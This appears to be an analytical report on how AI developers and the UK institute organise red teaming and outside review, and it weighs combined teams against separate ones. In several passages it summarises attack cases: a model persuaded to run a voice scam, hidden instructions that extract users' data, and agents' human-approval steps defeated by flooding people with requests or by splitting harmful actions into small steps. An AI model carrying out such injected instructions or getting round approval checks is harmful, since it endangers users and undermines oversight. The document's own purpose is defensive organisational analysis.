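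A reviewer's formal rights are a poor guide to how much the public will learn. For the October review, Anthropic could veto publication or cut any passage. It cut nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change any conclusions during the company's check. For the November assessment, METR had a stronger right. It could disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and say whether its findings depended significantly on the removed material. Yet Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from that assessment.

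The right to describe the cuts was still useful. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, came with a statement that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it. A reader can reasonably put more weight on the published evidence in that report than in November's, but couldn't know this without the two statements.

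Outside review can also improve the developer's own work. Anthropic says its first search for hacking incidents missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. It found them in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and discovered the fourth incident among them.

The public still has to trust the reviewer. Brinsa quotes METR's view that the November redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR worked from records and interviews, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance. A second reviewer with the same access would help, because readers could compare two judgements. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) notes that the trust that helps oversee Anthropic could have requested an outside review but had not.

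Review also takes time. METR's assessments of the August report appeared 67 and 83 days after its publication, when the mid-July models it covered were more than three months old. If a company releases new models quickly, a careful review may describe the previous generation.

Each reviewer who holds restricted material gives thieves another target. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its own systems. In March 2026 someone stole a key that gave access to public models and ran up a large bill. In May attackers probed the systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. A developer might reasonably share the scores from a weapons test with a reviewer but let her read the most dangerous answers only on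 the developer's premises.

These METR reviews all concern misalignment or the automation of research. Social-harm testing needs different reviewers, because the people best able to check a summary about caste or disability are often those who face the prejudice. They would need to read the full conversations about their own group but not the weapons material. A combined team could arrange this fairly easily if it kept separate files from the start. Removing dangerous details from thousands of mixed transcripts later would take time from the few specialists who judge the weapons tests.

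## Should one team do both jobs, or several?

A large developer probably does best with a shared group of testers and tools, a specialist in charge of each kind of risk, and some testing hours reserved for each. This conclusion is based on argument and the records of a few organisations, not on a direct comparison of combined and separate teams. Those organisations are also poor examples of the two designs. Microsoft has one red team for both jobs but sends much of the work elsewhere, and Anthropic has several teams whose subjects overlap.

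### Microsoft's combined team

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar formed Microsoft's AI Red Team in 2018 with security experts who looked for ordinary software flaws and ways to fool older machine-learning models. Forough Poursabzi was leading other researchers who studied whether generative AI could harm people, with or without an attacker. The two groups soon joined forces, according to Microsoft's July 2024 article *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*. When the article appeared, the team included a linguist, a neuroscientist and a national security specialist, and its members spoke 17 languages.

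Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their red team had conducted more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. In 2021 the team worked mainly on application security. Since then it has increasingly looked for harmful content, though it still tests for data theft and software hijacking.

This trend doesn't show how the team divides its time between social harms and catastrophic risks, because Microsoft sorts its operations differently. Its "safety" category covers harmful content, from hate speech to child abuse, and its "security" category covers attacks such as data theft. A chatbot that gave weapons instructions would presumably fall under safety, as would one that produced slurs. The team works on both kinds of risk. Briefly's *This Microsoft security team stress-tests AI for its worst-case scenarios*, a short summary of a Fast Company article, lists loss of control and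 chemical, biological and nuclear threats among the team's subjects.

The team's workload has grown quickly. It carried out 67 operations in 2024, according to DIGIT, and more than 100 in 2025, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). Microsoft staff reviewed far more generative AI products and features before release, nearly 2,500 between July 2025 and June 2026. One operation can cover several products, and the two counts are for different twelve-month periods, but the red team is very unlikely to have tested most of those products and features. It concentrates on new technologies that could have a large impact.

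Other people do the rest of the work. Product teams assess their own systems, and a central group runs benchmarks on subjects from biology research to AI companionship. For Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, the product team ran automated tests and its own red teaming, and more than 250 clinicians from over two dozen countries helped evaluate the answers. For Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings, the AI Red Team helped identify the main risks, and the developers ran their own tests.

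This arrangement eases the competition for the red team's time, because many tests for everyday harms never reach it. But those tests are less independent, because a product team has to look for faults in something it wants to release, while the AI Red Team is separate from the people who build the products.

Microsoft also relies heavily on outsiders. Over the past year it has worked with ten firms that do general red teaming and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks, including biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (May 2026) described the expertise needed for national security testing as "uniquely held" by government institutes and the agencies they work with.

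Two months later, the company announced the External Red Team Alliance. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* explains that many of the highest-risk failures require specialist, linguistic or regional knowledge that no single internal team can fully replicate. The alliance consists of a network of specialists who can join particular tests and gifts to 18 university laboratories. The gifts may be modest. According to NYU (2026), one laboratory received $25,000. If all 18 received the same amount, the total would be $450,000, less than a quarter of the cost of Active Site's laboratory trial. The money is unrestricted, so the laboratories don't have to use it to test Microsoft's products. The network of specialists seems more likely than the gifts to fill gaps in the red team's knowledge before a release.

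The team's recent publications are only weak evidence that security is again taking over its priorities. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* describes seven kinds of failure that the team added to its list for AI agents in June 2026, and all seven concern security. But the list covers only agents, and an agent with access to email and files is an obvious target for hackers.

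### Anthropic's overlapping teams

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team studies what advanced models mean for national security. The subjects listed on its website are cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. In March 2026 Anthropic put the team into a new Anthropic Institute, along with its Societal Impacts and Economic Research teams. The institute began with about 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*.

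The two jobs have stayed mostly separate, although this looks like a merger of the two kinds of red teaming. In the announcement, Anthropic described Societal Impacts as a team that studies how people use AI in the real world, which is different from attacking a model before release. Under the institute's research agenda, which Anthropic (2026) published in May, the Frontier Red Team takes many of the questions about weapons, hacking and other threats, while Societal Impacts takes those about AI's effects on people and institutions, such as whether people lose the habit of critical thinking.

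A different team, Safeguards, tests for most everyday harms, and the announcement doesn't include it in the institute. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that Safeguards checks replies about child exploitation and self-harm, and compares answers about jobs and healthcare when the prompt mentions a person's gender, race or religion. It also works with governments and private companies to run uplift tests for cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. So Safeguards, rather than the Frontier Red Team, has something close to a combined mandate. Anthropic's list of research teams also includes Alignment, which works on the risks of the models themselves.

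Anthropic's formal rules separate the risks more sharply than its staff do. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, one compliance framework covers CBRN threats, cyber offence, sabotage by AI, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The company assesses discrimination, child safety and election integrity outside it. But a job advertisement for the Frontier Red Team, reposted by The Rundown AI, was for someone who would "focus less on acute catastrophic risks" and work with Societal Impacts and Safeguards to study risks from AI's growing role in ordinary life. One sample project was to build and study a business run by AI.

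The arrangements at OpenAI and Google are less clear. OpenAI set up a Preparedness team for catastrophic risks in 2023, but its 2024 list for outside testers included both kinds of risk. A shared list doesn't show which employees were responsible for each subject. Google had a separate programme for fairness testing in 2022. Tech Brew's *How Microsoft and Google use AI red teams to stress test* (2022) describes how Google's staff first considered a product's uses and its intended and unintended users, then tested it on sensitive characteristics such as religion, gender and sexual orientation. Either company may have reorganised since, so these accounts are poor evidence of how they divide the work today.

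### How the UK institute's remit narrowed

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to examine risks ranging from social harms, such as bias and misinformation, to the extreme possibility of humanity losing control of AI. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee chair, Kyle (2025) wrote that it would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which his department was addressing elsewhere.

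In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement from the same day, Kyle (2025) described the change differently, arguing that the new name better reflected priorities the staff had always had, and that their work "doesn't centre on" free speech or on deciding what counts as bias. Both accounts could be accurate, since a subject can be in an organisation's remit without being central to its work. If the institute had done little testing for bias, the change would have had little effect on that testing, but it still ended a public commitment. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that the government had cut bias out of the AI Security Institute's remit and risked neglecting harms it had promised to tackle.

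The objection seems stronger given where the work went. In his letter, Kyle names two alternatives: a Fairness Innovation Challenge that supports new ways of dealing with bias, and work on AI assurance, which is meant to help the economy adopt AI safely. He does not say that either involves testing the most advanced models before release. The institute has partnerships with the companies that build those models, but the part of the department that took over bias may not have the access needed to test for it.

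The institute kept some social harms in its remit, including fraud and child sexual abuse, and Kyle announced a new criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The new remit depends more on whether a harm is a crime than on how severe it is. It covers a scam that takes one person's savings but may not cover a biased hiring tool that turns away thousands of qualified people.

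The institute has since gone beyond even that boundary by studying how well chatbots persuade people about politics and how people come to rely on them emotionally, neither of which has to involve crime. Its staff can evidently study some social harms under a security remit. But a published study of emotional reliance helps users less than a test that could change a product before release.

This history could be an argument against combined mandates, because a minister was able to remove half of a team's mandate with just a letter. But a separate institute for bias might have been no safer, since a minister could have closed it or cut its budget. The clearer lesson is that whoever moves a subject to another team needs to move the people, money and model access with it.

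The table gives the main division of testing and research in the three organisations.

| Organisation | Everyday social harms | Weapons and cyberattacks | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | AI Red Team for new, high-impact technology; product teams for much of the rest | AI Red Team, with specialist firms and government institutes | AI Red Team covers loss of control |
| Anthropic | Safeguards | Frontier Red Team and Safeguards | Alignment, with the Frontier Red Team on autonomous systems |
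| UK institute since 2025 | Fraud, child sexual abuse and some research on other harms | The institute, with defence and security agencies | The institute |

### What one team makes easier

A single team can quickly reuse a new jailbreak on other subjects. With separate teams, somebody first has to write up the jailbreak, realise that it matters to the other team, and send it over. A single team is therefore faster, but separate teams can still share methods through common tools such as Microsoft's PyRIT, which is free for testers at any company.

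Failures that cross categories are a better argument for one team. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a test in which Microsoft's testers got a language model to take part in a scam by assuring it that no users would be harmed. The testers gave the model advice on persuasion and connected it to speech software so it could speak with a victim. The danger came from combining a persuasive model with easily available tools, so a team that read only the model's text might have recorded an ordinary jailbreak, and one that looked only for software flaws might have found nothing wrong.

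In another operation, testers wrote prompts in languages with little training data to discover a system's internal functions. They then hid instructions in outside content to make the system write a script that ran those functions and extracted users' private data. Teams usually consider such languages a matter for bias and content testing, but here testers used them in the first step of a data theft.

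Agents create similar overlaps between psychology and security. Many agents must ask a person to approve risky actions, and Microsoft's testers found that they could exploit weaknesses in this approval step more consistently than any other failure. One way was to send people so many requests that they approved them without much thought, and another was to split a harmful action into small steps, none of which clearly needed review. A psychologist might predict that people would stop reading the requests, and a security engineer would know how an attacker could take advantage of that.

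These cases suggest that a company with separate teams should sometimes put people from both on the same product, especially if the product can act on a user's behalf. They don't prove that separate teams would have missed the failures, because Microsoft had no separate teams to compare and chose which cases to publish.

A single team also handles uneven workloads better. Suppose a company has ten testers, and this week its social-harm tests need seven people while its weapons tests need three. With two fixed teams of five, the social-harm team would be two people short while two of the weapons testers had nothing to do. A single team could do all the work if two of the testers can switch subjects.

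Supporters of a single team also want one recommendation on whether to release a model. If separate teams report to different executives, one may approve a model while another is still worried, and nobody may compare their reasons. But a company can solve this with a shared review. In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint board to review models before release, and Microsoft describes using it for GPT-4. Staff from both companies prepared records of how they had found, measured and managed the risks. If one board could consider evidence from two companies, a similar board could do the same for two teams within one company.

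Anthropic gets a similar effect by reporting both kinds of risk in one release document. For Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it reported that its cybersecurity safeguards were extremely difficult to break, but also that some replies about suicide and self-harm had got worse. It largely dealt with those replies by changing the instructions that its claude.ai service gives the model. That change would not by itself reach people who use the model through another company's app.

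Anthropic again reported mixed results for the later Claude Mythos 5.1, which rarely refused harmless requests but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. An executive who read only the cybersecurity findings would have missed this. The documents show that separate teams can report together, but not whether the people worried about self-harm could have delayed a release.

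A red team with a fixed launch date and no time to hire has to choose between the two kinds of harm, even if both have the same cause. Some people call this choice false. Siva Kumar told Ray that security, responsible AI and AI safety are "different facets of the same coin", and that customers need a team that looks at all of a system's risks before it reaches them. He is right that the risks are connected, since one weak safeguard can expose users to insults and help a scammer. A company can also hire more testers instead of choosing, and Microsoft's red team increased its operations by half in a year.

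### What separate teams protect

The flexibility that helps a single team in a busy week can also keep it from doing slow work. Suppose a newspaper reports that a company's image generator makes abusive pictures, and the manager moves all ten testers onto the problem. A month later there is another story, and the testers move again. Each move is sensible, but the study of biological uplift never starts. The same result follows from the multitask argument, even without emergencies, if managers reward work they can count. A separate weapons team has its own manager, who can refuse to lend people.

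If capability thresholds make only the weapons tests compulsory, a combined team may postpone its work on loneliness or bias at every launch. A separate team for social harms would keep working, although executives might still ignore it.

A rule for setting priorities might protect slow work without a second team. One proposal is for red teams to test whether products meet their written specifications and withstand realistic threats before they look for bias in the abstract. Bullwinkel and colleagues support the part about realistic threats. They advise testers to start with what a system can do and where people will use it, because the same model poses much greater risks when summarising patients' records than when helping with creative writing. They also recommend trying simple attacks first, since real attackers tend to use them.

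The proposal is a fair criticism of vague testing. A team that tries to find out whether a model "is biased" may never agree on what would count as an answer. But a specification can include a rule against bias. Copilot Cowork is supposed to refuse requests to profile people by protected characteristics, such as race or religion, and a tester can check this as directly as a rule about passwords.

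Specifications also leave out whatever the people who write them didn't think of. A company that had never heard of caste discrimination would not write a rule against it, so a team that tested only the written rules would miss it. Realism doesn't necessarily favour catastrophic risks, because for most products a user in distress is far more realistic than a terrorist with a laboratory. The proposal works better as a way to choose tests within each kind of risk than as a reason to put one kind first.

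Expertise is a stronger reason for separation. Microsoft, which has one of the best-known combined teams, says that no internal team can cover all the knowledge required. It wrote this while promoting its new alliance, but it was also admitting a limit of its own team. It responded by bringing in specialists to support a single team instead of dividing the team. That works if the specialists are available before a release and the permanent staff know when to call them.

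A dedicated team can stay with one subject for longer. Throughout 2025, Anthropic's staff entered Claude in hacking competitions designed mainly for people. Claude often finished in the top quarter but fell behind the best human teams on the hardest challenges. A year of such contests gives testers a detailed picture of what a model can and can't do. Testers who had to switch to self-harm conversations every other week would probably find it harder to build that picture, though a large combined team could assign a few people to hacking full time.

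Secrecy can be a further reason to separate some of the work. Tiered disclosure already requires separate files for dangerous details, and the rules about who may read them also affect hiring. US security clearances generally require citizenship, so a team that recruits around the world to cover 17 languages will include people who can't see classified facts about nuclear weapons. Hiring only people who could get a clearance would exclude many of those best able to recognise prejudice in other countries. A small cleared group or a government institute avoids this conflict, because it can tell the rest of the team that a model failed without explaining which part of the answer was correct.

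Separating the teams completely creates its own security problem, because the cleared group may not be allowed to describe a jailbreak that also works on other subjects. Someone has to be able to quickly remove the weapons content from a report and share the jailbreak method with the other teams.

### Designs between one team and several

Company size limits the options. A company with three testers can't usefully split them into separate teams. It can work out which risks its products actually pose, hire specialists to help with the worst of them, and avoid uses that no one it can afford to hire can test. The designs below matter mostly for companies that could choose either arrangement.

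#### Reserved hours

A manager can reserve a minimum number of hours for each kind of risk and assign the rest as needed. Suppose ten testers have 400 hours a week, and the manager reserves 120 for each kind. If a scandal creates enough harassment testing to fill all 400 hours, that testing gets 280, and the weapons work continues with 120. The same rule reserves 120 hours a week for harassment testing in the weeks before a deadline for weapons tests.

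Reserving hours for the catastrophic search also protects against a wrong estimate of how bad a catastrophe would be. In the invented example with forty social failures, reserving 200 of the 1,000 hours reduces the total value by about 10% if the catastrophic loss is 100, and increases it by about 24% if the loss is 660, compared with spending every hour on the social failures. A manager who isn't sure which figure is right may reasonably risk the 10% reduction for the chance of the 24% increase.

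None of the organisations described here has published results from using reserved hours, so the case for them still rests on argument alone. Testers can fill 120 hours with old prompts that the model already refuses, and the timesheet will look the same, so somebody who understands the subject has to check how they used the time. A reserve can also be too small to be useful, since 20 hours a week isn't enough to run a laboratory trial.

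#### Shared tools and specialist leads

In this design, one group maintains the attack software and the records, and a specialist in each subject chooses the tests and judges the results. Generalists move between subjects. The self-harm specialist might be a clinician who never writes a jailbreak, and the biology specialist might spend most of the week reading answers that generalists have collected.

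Microsoft credits PyRIT with speeding up its testing, but it hasn't published a comparison with a team working without the software. Google DeepMind's STAR results support having generalists attack the model and people with relevant knowledge judge the results, at least for hate speech and stereotypes, though this division may work less well for biology.

The leads need some power over the schedule, because if they only advise, a manager can still give every hour to the subject whose results are easiest to count. Giving each lead control of a reserved share of the hours provides much of the protection of separate teams while keeping one set of tools.

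#### Outside experts

Of the four designs, using outside experts has the best evidence behind it, because several developers can cite failures that outsiders found. For example, participants in Anthropic's public test found a universal jailbreak. In a smaller example on the social side, Anthropic worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, during the 2024 US election. They looked for cases in which Claude might give outdated voting information, and Anthropic then addressed the problem by adding a banner that sent users to a reliable source.

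Specialists can also change what a red team counts as a good answer. Anthropic consulted ThroughLine, which provides online crisis support, about conversations on self-harm, and used the advice to teach Claude to reply more carefully instead of simply refusing to talk. A red team without that knowledge could easily have counted every refusal as a success.

However, outsiders depend on the developer for access, and they usually leave when the contract ends. The company also has to suspect a problem before it can hire the right person to look for it. Someone on the permanent staff therefore has to know enough about each subject to notice when the team lacks the expertise it needs.

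#### Rules for passing findings on

Every design except a very small single team involves handing findings to someone else. Microsoft's red team sends the problems it finds to a measurement team, which assesses how serious they are, and other groups then fix them. The company also uses one set of published severity levels for both security flaws and content problems, so different teams can describe a finding in the same terms.

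Handovers lose information even when everyone is careful. If 90% of findings survive each handover, only 81% survive two. The loss could be worse for a finding that crosses categories, because the first person to read it may judge it only by the category it was filed under. A jailbreak that produced a mild insult may look trivial to someone who grades insults, though the same jailbreak might also unlock instructions for a cyberattack. A useful rule would require testers to report the method separately from the harm and to send any new method to every lead within a day or so.

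Microsoft's description shows that such a procedure exists at a large company, but Microsoft has not published how many findings get lost, how long repairs take, or whether social and catastrophic findings are handled at the same speed. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the procedure works.

Some companies avoid handovers by letting one group both find and fix a problem. The team behind Microsoft's first MAI image generator found that the model might draw children when a prompt only implied them, as in "people jumping on a trampoline". The team made the filter more sensitive and accepted that it would then block some harmless pictures. But this meant that the people who built the model also decided how much extra blocking was acceptable.
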